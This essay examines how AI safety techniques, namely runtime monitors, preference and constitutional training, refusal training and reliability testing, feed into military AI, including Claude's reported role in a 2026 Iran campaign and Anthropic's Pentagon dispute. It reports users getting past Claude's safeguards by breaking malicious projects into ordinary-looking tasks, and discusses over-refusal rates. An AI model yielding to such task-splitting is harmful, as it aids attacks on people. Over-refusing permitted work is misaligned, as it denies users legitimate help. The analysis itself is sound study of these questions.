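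The X-62A's record is only a partial guide to how safe these aircraft will be. These aircraft have no pilot on board to take over when a safety trip turns the AI off, so they need an automatic backup or a dependable radio link. A crash would kill no crew, though, and the Air Force may accept more risk. The X-62A's tests were also easier than war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they did not involve real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. James Valpiani, who ran the test pilot school when the dogfights became public and later managed the work at DARPA, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in war and how far people can trust it.

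### Safety engineering as military capability

Of the techniques covered so far, runtime assurance is the clearest case of safety engineering and military capability being the same work. An army with a better-calibrated detector can choose between making fewer mistakes and processing more targets, whereas the trips on the X-62A protected the pilots and, by doing so, let developers fly unproven agents and improve them within hours. Air Combat Command sees Auto GCAS in much the same way. It counts the jets the system saves as preserved combat capability, and cites an estimate that every dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of aircraft.

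The safety layer probably affected how fast the Air Force got AI pilots more than whether it got them. Without the safety trips, developers could still have used small drones or tested each agent for months before flying it.

Much of this work was military from the start, which also weakens it as evidence of spillover. An AFRL employee is the lead author of both runtime assurance papers, and the Air Force funded the blending experiments. But the methods are general. Singletary runs a company that sells safety software for robots, and an earlier version of his team's method brought a small drone from over 100 kilometres per hour to a stop at a virtual fence. Civilian advances in such software would be easy to use in a combat aircraft.

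### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor needs a rule that software can evaluate from measurements, a way to predict when the aircraft will break it, and a safe alternative action. Some limits meet these conditions much better than others.

| Limit | Formal rule | What the software has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | Altitude − minimum ≥ 0 | The aircraft's altitude |
| Separation | Distance − 30 metres ≥ 0 | Where both aircraft are |
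| Geographic boundary | Distance inside the boundary ≥ 0 | The aircraft's position |
| Human control of weapons | No release without a valid command | Whether an operator sent the command |
| Attack only lawful targets | No comparable rule | A person's role, actions and perhaps intentions |

Even a simple rule can be hard to apply. The Air Force had software to prevent mid-air collisions ready by 2017, but around 2021 AFRL was still looking for a suitable data link for aircraft to share their positions, which an enemy aircraft would not do.

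Identifying lawful targets is harder. A man carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer, and a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be surrendering. No sensor measures these differences directly, and no equation of motion predicts them. A weapon can usually hold fire as an easy, safe alternative, but there is no reliable test for when it should.

A safety monitor should not depend on the kind of software it checks. A rule requiring a more than 95% probability that a target is lawful would break this principle, because the probability would have to come from a learned classifier. If snow or a disguise caused the classifier to misidentify a target, the monitor would approve the mistake.

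A list of protected sites is easier to enforce because a drone can check its aim point against it, but the check depends on accurate intelligence. Auto GCAS can rely on its terrain map because terrain rarely changes, whereas the military's records reportedly did not show a school in Minab.

A monitor can override even its operators if the limit is precise enough. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* describes an experiment at Eglin Air Force Base in which engineers programmed a small drone to fly beyond its permitted area, and a "watchdog" feature overrode the programmed route. An order to attack the wrong person inside the permitted area would not violate that limit. Software can just as easily enforce the rule that a human must decide on every weapon release, because it only has to check for a valid command, but the person who sends the command still has to judge whether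 the target is lawful.

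## Instruction-following and language models in military planning

A safety monitor can check that an operator sent a command, but not that the machine interpreted it as the operator intended. This is a serious problem for a language model, though hardly one for a jet that accepts a short list of commands, because a staff officer can ask the model for anything that fits in a sentence, such as which bridges an armoured brigade could use to reach the coast by Friday. A model is useful for such work only if it has been trained to follow instructions, and the methods for that training came largely from alignment research.

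### From predicting text to doing as asked

A language model is first trained on an enormous collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If an officer typed the question about bridges into a model at this stage, it might continue with three more questions about bridges, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers turn the model into an assistant with further training, which can use examples, human preferences or written principles.

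The simplest method is training on examples. People write requests with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers. But good answers take a long time to write, and the examples never show the model a bad answer to avoid.

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has people compare answers because that is faster than writing them.

1. The model gives several answers to the same request x.
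2. People rank the answers from best to worst.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score r(x, y) that fits the rankings. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between their scores, so a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.
4. Software adjusts the assistant so that its answers get high scores.

The goal in the last step is

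max over π of E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to request x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage of training, and E is the average over requests and the assistant's answers. The score r(x, y) is higher for answers that people would probably like. The rest of the formula is a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, and β sets its size. If the assistant becomes ten times as likely as before to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. Without a penalty, the assistant tends to find strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

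The formula does not specify whose preferences r represents. The same method would produce an assistant that suits nurses or one that suits staff officers, depending on who provides the rankings. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes preference data as a relatively coarse signal, better for instilling general habits such as honesty than for instilling one person's priorities.

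Training from written principles replaces many of the human rankings. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model answered harmful requests, then used a principle to criticise and rewrite its answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. The model then chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human rankings on harmfulness, though people still ranked answers for helpfulness.

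Bai and colleagues warned that their own method was dual-use. They wrote that moving from prompts to human feedback and then to written principles makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, including pernicious ones. They also worried that developers who needed less human feedback might release systems that people had not observed closely. They offered no measurements to support the dual-use warning, but it is hard to dispute, because someone with different aims can write principles to suit them.

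An early experiment showed how much this kind of training could add to a model's usefulness. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on examples and human preferences. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but neither kind of training. The experiment measured raters' preferences on requests typical of OpenAI's customers, not the small model's knowledge. Every leading model now gets such training, so it no longer distinguishes one from another, and much of the recent progress on long tasks comes from practice on problems with checkable answers.

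### Helpfulness and refusal

Preference training can make a language model more or less useful for military purposes, depending on which answers raters favour. If they favour complete and accurate answers, the model becomes more helpful to anyone who uses it, including an enemy. If they favour polite refusals of certain requests, the model learns to refuse, which blocks some uses for some users.

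In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a concern about helpfulness. They argue that deliberate misuse depends on alignment, because operators cannot reliably get a misaligned system to act on their goals. Their argument is about future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work, though they think a milder form of the tradeoff might exist today. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that some approaches in principle need not. Training models to refuse requests looks like one such approach, provided that they refuse the right ones.

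*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that do not deserve compliance, such as absurd rules or rules imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even when the request posed no separate safety concern. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule and still declined to help.

Commercial models are much less strict about some military requests. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that researchers at Vals AI found that about half of them identified military targets when first asked, and that nearly all the others were easily persuaded to. These were separate tests, so they can't show that any one model makes both mistakes. Together they suggest that trained refusal depends more on how a request sounds than on the consequences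 of granting it.

A refusal is also less of an obstacle for a large buyer than for a small one. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If one company's model won't do a task, a planner may be able to use another company's model.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

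The best-known military use of an instruction-following model is Central Command's use of Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used it to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, at more than twice the pace of the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

They cite the *Washington Post*, whose opening paragraph was more careful. That paragraph, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*, cites three people familiar with Maven and credits the system with drawing insights from satellite, surveillance and other intelligence, and with helping to provide targeting and set priorities. Maven contains much besides Claude and was searching drone footage years before it included a language model, so its achievements are not necessarily due to Claude.

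Other reports are no more specific about what the model did:

- Two sources told CBS News that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it, but the Pentagon did not say exactly how (CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*).
- The *Wall Street Journal* listed "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*
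- Reuters could not determine how the military had used the tools, according to the summary in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran* (2026).

"Target identification" could mean that Claude proposed targets nobody had considered, ranked targets analysts had already chosen, or summarised reports for the people who chose the targets. These roles carry very different degrees of responsibility, and the public accounts are consistent with all three. They also leave out how often Claude was wrong and how often people rejected its suggestions.

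The military seems to have had plenty of targets for the rest of the campaign. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that it was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They also cite a claim in Manson's book on Maven that the programme has since sped targeting up to 5,000 targets in a single day. If that is roughly right, aircraft, munitions and commanders' decisions probably limited the number of strikes more than software did.

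It is unclear how much of the speed came from alignment training. Officers could hardly have used Claude without that training, since a raw text predictor is a poor assistant, but other factors could also explain the faster tempo. Maven put many sources of data into one system, planners may have prepared target lists long before the war, and a more capable model reads intelligence reports better for reasons unrelated to alignment. Separating these effects would require comparing similar staffs that had the same data but different models, and nobody has published such a comparison.

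There is better evidence that the military depended on the tool. Hours before the attack, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of the contract dispute with Anthropic, but according to Olson, Claude was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. That could mean that planners found it valuable, or only that engineers had connected it to many systems.

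### An Iran-linked user and the US Navy

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Claude had also helped a user linked to Iran develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user built software to track ships from public information and compiled what Anthropic calls "targeting handbooks", which included names of US personnel taken from the captions of military photographs. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in shipboard equipment.

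CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* presented the case as an attempt to target the Navy, but Anthropic does not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack. Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, notes that the company named neither the user nor the ships and bases involved. He adds that much of the information was already public, so Claude's contribution was to automate collecting, analysing and packaging it. This is staff work, and it is plausibly much of what a language model would do at Central Command.

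Anthropic banned the account, developed ways to detect similar misuse, and shared intelligence with government authorities. In describing the case, the company does not mention Claude refusing any requests. It caught the misuse by monitoring its own service, but only after the user had compiled the material.

In other cases that Anthropic disclosed at the same time, Claude's refusals were uneven. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but the safeguards were less consistent when requests for the same project looked like small, ordinary tasks. They blocked many but not all requests from a group in northern Yemen that was writing guidance software for rockets. After its test of a guided rocket apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. This is a hard problem for any safeguard based on the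 content of requests, because a program that plots ships' positions is useful to both a port authority and an enemy navy.

Bans are also limited because users may have tools that don't depend on Claude. The group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without it. A researcher in China, whose targeting software had a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan, was running another model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic cannot ban anyone from using that model.

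Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, not typical. People who gave up after a refusal would be unlikely to appear among them, so the cases can't show how often refusal succeeds.

### Matching a machine to a chosen medic

Most preference training gives everyone much the same assistant. DARPA's In the Moment programme instead tries to match a system to a particular person. DARPA (2022) announced it as a way to build trusted algorithms for difficult military decisions. Its main test case has been battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. Turek, who ran the programme at its launch, explained that ordinary AI evaluation needs people to agree on the right answers, but that experts often disagree about triage. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, the programme's central question is whether aligning AI with individual people makes them more willing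 to delegate decisions to it.

Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios around six traits, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well. They used open-source models without further training. They described a trait in the model's instructions and told it to decide like someone with a lot of that trait or very little. In a more elaborate version, the software collected five answers under each instruction. Each answer under the desired instruction counted as a vote for the choice it gave, and each answer under the opposite instruction counted as a vote against the choice it gave.

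The table shows how often two of the models made the choice that matched the target.

| Method | Llama 2 (13B), high target | Llama 2 (13B), low target | Falcon (7B), high target | Falcon (7B), low target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about the trait | 49% | 51% | 61% | 39% |
| Instruction | 80% | 76% | 58% | 39% |
| Instruction and voting | 83% | 86% | 47% | 49% |

Without an instruction, a model makes the same choices whatever the target is, so its two scores add up to 100%. Llama 2's rise above 80% on both targets therefore shows that instructions can steer its decisions, while Falcon's scores show almost no such effect. These models are long out of date. The researchers also designed the choices so that people could easily tell which trait each one expressed, which would be harder with real casualties. The scores measure agreement with a target, not how many patients would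 survive.

In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The ordinary model chooses to treat the thief first. When the same model is aligned to high moral desert, it chooses the other person because he has more "moral merit". This brings its decisions closer to those of a certain kind of medic, but arguably makes them medically worse.

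*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from later experiments with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four traits in each participant, including how far they favoured casualties from their own unit and how much weight they gave to personal safety. They then showed the participants decisions by AI systems that matched these traits to different degrees. Participants trusted the systems more when the match was closer, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

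Participants chose an aligned system over a baseline one 85% of the time. The figure doesn't show how often they would hand over a decision they could make themselves, because both options were machines. Kitware has described the programme's goal in both ways. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to raise the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. Its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same numbers as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a far bigger change. British and American scientists tested medics' willingness to rely on such systems again in October 2025, at bases including Colchester and Brize Norton (Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*).

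A method that makes officers comfortable leaving triage to a machine might make them comfortable delegating other decisions too, though none of this is weapons research. The second phase has moved on to cybersecurity, and Kitware describes it as enabling "human-off-the-loop delegation". The triage work also shows how aligning a system with a person can conflict with the law. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a system that faithfully copied a medic who favours his own unit could violate the convention.

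### Obedience and unlawful orders

From an operator's point of view, a refusal is a reliability failure. A medic who asks how a nerve agent affects the lungs needs an answer at once, even if the question looks like a request for help with a weapon. A planner can't build a schedule around a tool that might refuse the next step or start refusing after a software update. Developers have adapted some models to refuse fewer military requests, as FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues describe in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026).

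A force that eliminates refusal also loses a check on its own mistakes and crimes. A soldier who knows that the "barracks" on a target list is now a school can object. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs many people to comply, and some may refuse. A system that never refuses would help that ruler, and would also obey an enemy who had stolen an officer's login.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives a reason to build this into the agent instead of relying on punishment. People obey the law partly because they fear punishment, but an AI agent may have quite different motives, and a very capable one might be impossible to disable. An agent that treated the law as binding in itself would comply even without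 the threat of punishment.

Models already refuse the most blatant requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a test by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. *The Law-Following AI Framework* calls these abilities encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that they would hold up against determined opponents, in long conversations or in more autonomous uses.

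A high refusal rate on unlawful requests is also not enough to make a model usable, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Suppose a headquarters makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unlawful, and its model refuses 98% of the unlawful ones and 5% of the lawful ones. It refuses 98 unlawful requests and 495 lawful ones, so 83% of its refusals are mistakes. Officers seeing this would probably ask for a model that never refuses, even if they didn't want to break the law. Reducing mistaken refusals may therefore help the proposal more than raising the refusal rate on unlawful requests from 98% to 99%.

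The harder cases are orders that look lawful. A model that relied on the same outdated records as the planner would have no basis for flagging a strike like the one on the school in Minab. Military law commonly expects soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and developers could hold AI agents to a similar standard and have them refer doubtful orders to a legal adviser. Armed forces would find that easier to accept than a company's usage policy, because they already have to follow the law. But a model's developer chooses which interpretation of the law it learns, and the developer of a military model may well be the government whose orders the model is supposed to check.

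## How reliability decides whether a weapon is fielded

A machine's ability to recognise tanks or refuse unlawful orders matters in war only once a military decides to use it. In making that decision, an army weighs the weapon's benefits to the army against the harm the army would suffer from its failures. If a drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the passengers die, and the army loses a missile and some of its reputation. The army considers the deaths only to the extent that someone makes it care about them. Better reliability can therefore leave people worse off, by leading an army to use a weapon it would otherwise have kept in storage.

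### Two thresholds

Suppose each use of a weapon brings an average benefit B and fails with probability q. A failure costs the owner Cp, and it costs society as a whole, including the owner, Cs. The owner gains from using the weapon when

B − q × Cp > 0, which means q < B / Cp.

By the same reasoning, society gains when q < B / Cs. This limit is stricter than the owner's fielding threshold because Cs is larger than Cp.

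If B = 1, Cp = 20 and Cs = 100, the owner fields the weapon at any failure rate below 5%, but society gains only if the rate is below 1%.

| Failure rate | Owner's gain per use | Does the owner field it? | Society's gain per use, if fielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −0.6 | No | −7 |
| 3% | +0.4 | Yes | −2 |
| 0.5% | +0.9 | Yes | +0.5 |

At 8% the weapon stays in storage and harms nobody. Research that cuts the rate to 3% makes it a better weapon in engineering terms, but the owner then starts using it, and society loses 2 per use. A further cut to 0.5% makes its use beneficial. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the range in between the "dangerous valley", where a system is reliable enough for its owner to deploy but not for society to benefit. The paper is about companies that deploy powerful AI, and it makes the argument in words. The numbers above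 are invented.

Society's loss per use is greatest when the failure rate is just under 5%, barely low enough for the owner to field the weapon. Society then loses almost 4 per use, while the owner gains almost nothing. Research therefore does harm when it makes a weapon reliable enough to be fielded when it otherwise wouldn't be. If the weapon is already in service, the same research helps. Cutting the failure rate from 4% to 2% reduces society's loss from 3 per use to 1, though the owner might respond by using the weapon more.

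In the model, the owner knows the failure rate. Guest and colleagues assume much the same, but warn that a developer who is unsure of the risk could enter the valley unwittingly. Estimates can be badly wrong. The Air Force's experimental missile-recognition program was wrong about 75% of the time, while its confidence scores implied an error rate of 10%. In the example, an army that believes the failure rate is 3% when it is 8% will field the weapon, and society will lose 7 per use.

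Research on testing differs from research on performance because an accurate test can keep a bad weapon out of service. But it takes less testing to satisfy the weapon's owner than to protect everyone else. By the 3/n rule, 60 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, while showing that it is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure.

### Who shares the benefit

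The example counts the owner's whole benefit as a benefit to society, which is a generous assumption in war, where one side's successful strike is the other side's loss. Let s be the fraction of B that society enjoys. Its limit then becomes

q < s × B / Cs.

If s is 0.2, the limit falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the valley gets wider. If s is 0, society doesn't gain at any failure rate. If a ruler uses armed drones against protesters, s is negative, because the harm comes from the weapon doing what its owner wants. Even a weapon that never failed would make society worse off. Guest and colleagues treat this as a separate danger, the bad principal problem. They note that alignment helps a malicious principal by making the system both more useful and less risky to use.

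The fraction can also be greater than 1. A country that fights off an invasion may protect neighbours who contributed nothing to its defence. If s is 5, society's limit rises to 5%, the same as the owner's, and the valley disappears. If s is higher still, the owner is too cautious for society's good. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a case of this kind for American experiments with autonomous weapons, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. People may disagree about whether a valley exists because they disagree about whether a particular army ought to win.

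As one remedy, Guest and colleagues suggest a licensing body that can block a deployment. They reason that a government would gain less from the deployment than the developer would, and might represent society better. This reasoning works poorly for weapons, because the government that would issue the licence also owns the weapon. The alternative is to make failures more damaging to the owner, through military justice, legislative inquiries or the press. If these raised Cp from 20 to 50, the owner's threshold would fall from 5% to 2%.

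### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons try to do some of this from the inside. The last published version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" of three things:

- the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it;
- it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator;
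- it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, and later changes to the software require new tests.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first, and the head of acquisition for the second. Before fielding, the officials check the test results, the operators' training, a legal review, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or environment requires another review.

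Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or to software that is not part of a weapon system. CSIS considers this a growing gap, because software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones could soon select and engage those targets as the directive describes, while people still think of the drone as the weapon. It proposes extending the definition to the software.

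The directive also contains a fielding threshold. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. The head of research must oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive gives no values for them.

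An unintended engagement is one that hits people or things the operators did not mean to attack. It includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Civilian deaths that a commander expected and could lawfully accept do not count as failures under this definition. In the model, the directive moves part of society's cost onto the owner, and society still bears the rest.

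It is unclear how often the reviews have stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed a review, or officials had waived the requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver, available "in cases of urgent military need", one of the directive's significant loopholes.

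The prospect of a review may also have led developers to keep people in control. Tan describes the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril, which can find and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. They could count as autonomous weapons by some measures, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Tan adds that these kinds of restrictions often come from remaining technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and unforeseen interactions with the environment. As of July 2026, no report had contradicted the impression that the United States does not authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons.

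This is the best evidence that a reliability threshold restrains the Pentagon, but it is indirect, because law, politics and habit would also lead officers to keep the final decision.

### The June 2026 orders

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version had to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update was due by September 3, but by early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it. The 2023 rules apparently still apply, and nobody outside the government can say whether the new ones will make fielding easier.

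The organisation that would use such weapons has moved faster. On September 30 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to CSIS, the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the department requested roughly $54 billion for it for 2027. That request, though not an appropriation, gives a sense of how much benefit the department expects.

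The White House memorandum also orders agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections". It sets no budget for this work, which is subject to available funds. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Other parts of the memorandum order agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to bring in the most advanced models quickly. The administration thus wants both lower failure rates and earlier use, and weapons could be fielded before the research is done if agencies carry out the deployment orders first.

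### Safety research as a route to adoption

The administration had already explained in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) why it wants this research. It reasoned that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. Breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would therefore let the United States use AI more fully for national security.

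This model describes fielding from the owner's point of view, where unreliability is the obstacle and research is the way to overcome it. The plan does not mention what happens to the people harmed by failures, though its argument also applies outside weapons, for example to a hospital's software for reading X-rays.

The plan called for DARPA to lead a research programme, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. AI Forge, whose agenda DARPA published in June 2026, covers the same three subjects. It directs university researchers towards military problems that companies neglect, though DARPA hopes the companies it consulted will also invest in work on those problems.

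The control part of the agenda covers ways to keep AI systems within their operators' intent, such as correcting agents that drift from their instructions. Safety researchers work on the same problem because they fear losing control of AI altogether. In both cases the operator gains control, so whether society also benefits depends on the operator's aims and on how low the failure rate gets.

These documents are strong evidence of what the government expects but much weaker evidence that it is correct, because neither identifies a weapon that officials held back because it was unreliable and would have fielded if a better technique had been available.

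### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most public case of a supplier refusing over reliability. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on a later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company until February 27 to accept the new terms.

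Amodei refused on February 26, in the statement where he called frontier AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and said the department had not taken up his offer of joint research. He also said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to force the company to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. He called these threats contradictory because the department would be treating the company as a danger and its model as essential. He wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two prohibitions had not held back the military's use of Claude.

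President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and that on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in court, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Two of the three judges found that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued integration of Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The case was about the secretary's power to exclude a supplier, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Claude could be trusted to select targets.

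On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by November 20, so the exclusion remains in place.

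The Pentagon has also reduced its dependence on any one company by clearing eight for its most highly classified networks. The White House memorandum then required agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system the military relies on without the government's approval. It also required them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note that many people see the order to end contracts as a response to Anthropic. A supplier that refuses now risks losing its contracts, and the military can turn to a competitor whose model may be no more reliable.

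### Which reasons survive better technology

A refusal based on reliability implies a limit on the acceptable failure rate, and the reason for refusing is gone once the system's rate falls below that limit. Amodei limited his claim to "today" and did not say what rate would be acceptable. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the condition has been met, and a company under pressure from a large customer could decide too early that it has been met.

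The choice of limit also determines whether such a refusal protects anyone besides the customer. If Anthropic used the owner's limit of 5% in the example, it would start selling when the weapon was reliable enough for its owner to field but still did more harm than good, whereas with society's limit of 1% it would wait until the weapon did more good than harm. Amodei mentions the danger to civilians as well as to American troops, which suggests a limit closer to the stricter one. The joint research he proposed could have led to either result, depending on how far it reduced the failure rate and who decided when to stop.

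His other objections to autonomous weapons depend less on reliability. He argues that without proper oversight they can't be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops, and that they need guardrails that don't yet exist. Better models could supply some of the judgement, but laws and institutions have to determine who may order a strike and who answers for an unlawful one. Still, the objection about guardrails would also end if a government built adequate ones.

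The objection to mass domestic surveillance gets stronger as the technology improves. Amodei warns that AI can combine scattered records, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. An unreliable model would mix up people with similar names and produce profiles nobody could use, so the surveillance he fears depends on reliable models.

His stated reasons do not include the belief that a machine should never decide to kill. Someone who holds that belief could refuse to supply even a perfect weapon, and reliability research would not answer their objection.

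### Fielding without waiting

The valley matters only if unreliability keeps weapons out of service, and there is a good deal of evidence that it often doesn't. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time for the kind of testing that Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons. The strategy also explicitly ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

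The rule does not put a new model into a weapon, however, and much of what the military does with language models is office work. If a bad summary does its user little harm, say Cp = 2, the fielding threshold is 50%, and quick adoption is sensible. But a targeting staff may also use the same model, and there a bad summary can lead to a strike on the wrong building.

Projects closer to weapons also sometimes fall short of the department's standards. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials said that the Pentagon's weapons and other projects with AI capabilities do not always adhere closely to its AI guidelines. The surveyed projects included target recognition and ways of seeing through camouflage. A project can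 depart from the guidelines and still be reliable, but guidelines that developers can set aside do little to stop the Pentagon from fielding unreliable weapons.

Other countries may have gone further. Tan reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, a drone that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says that no country has fielded full autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but elsewhere says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. In an earlier case, a Turkish drone may have hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but the manufacturer denies that it was acting autonomously.

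Neither drone has public failure rates, so both may be more reliable than critics assume. But an army could have good reasons to use an unreliable one. According to CSIS, most drones that lose their radio link become scrap, so the alternative to a drone that often picks the wrong target may be one that crashes. Cheap drones also cost the owner little when they fail, and the civilians in danger may live on the other side of the front. If these factors lower Cp from 20 to 5, the fielding threshold rises to 20%.

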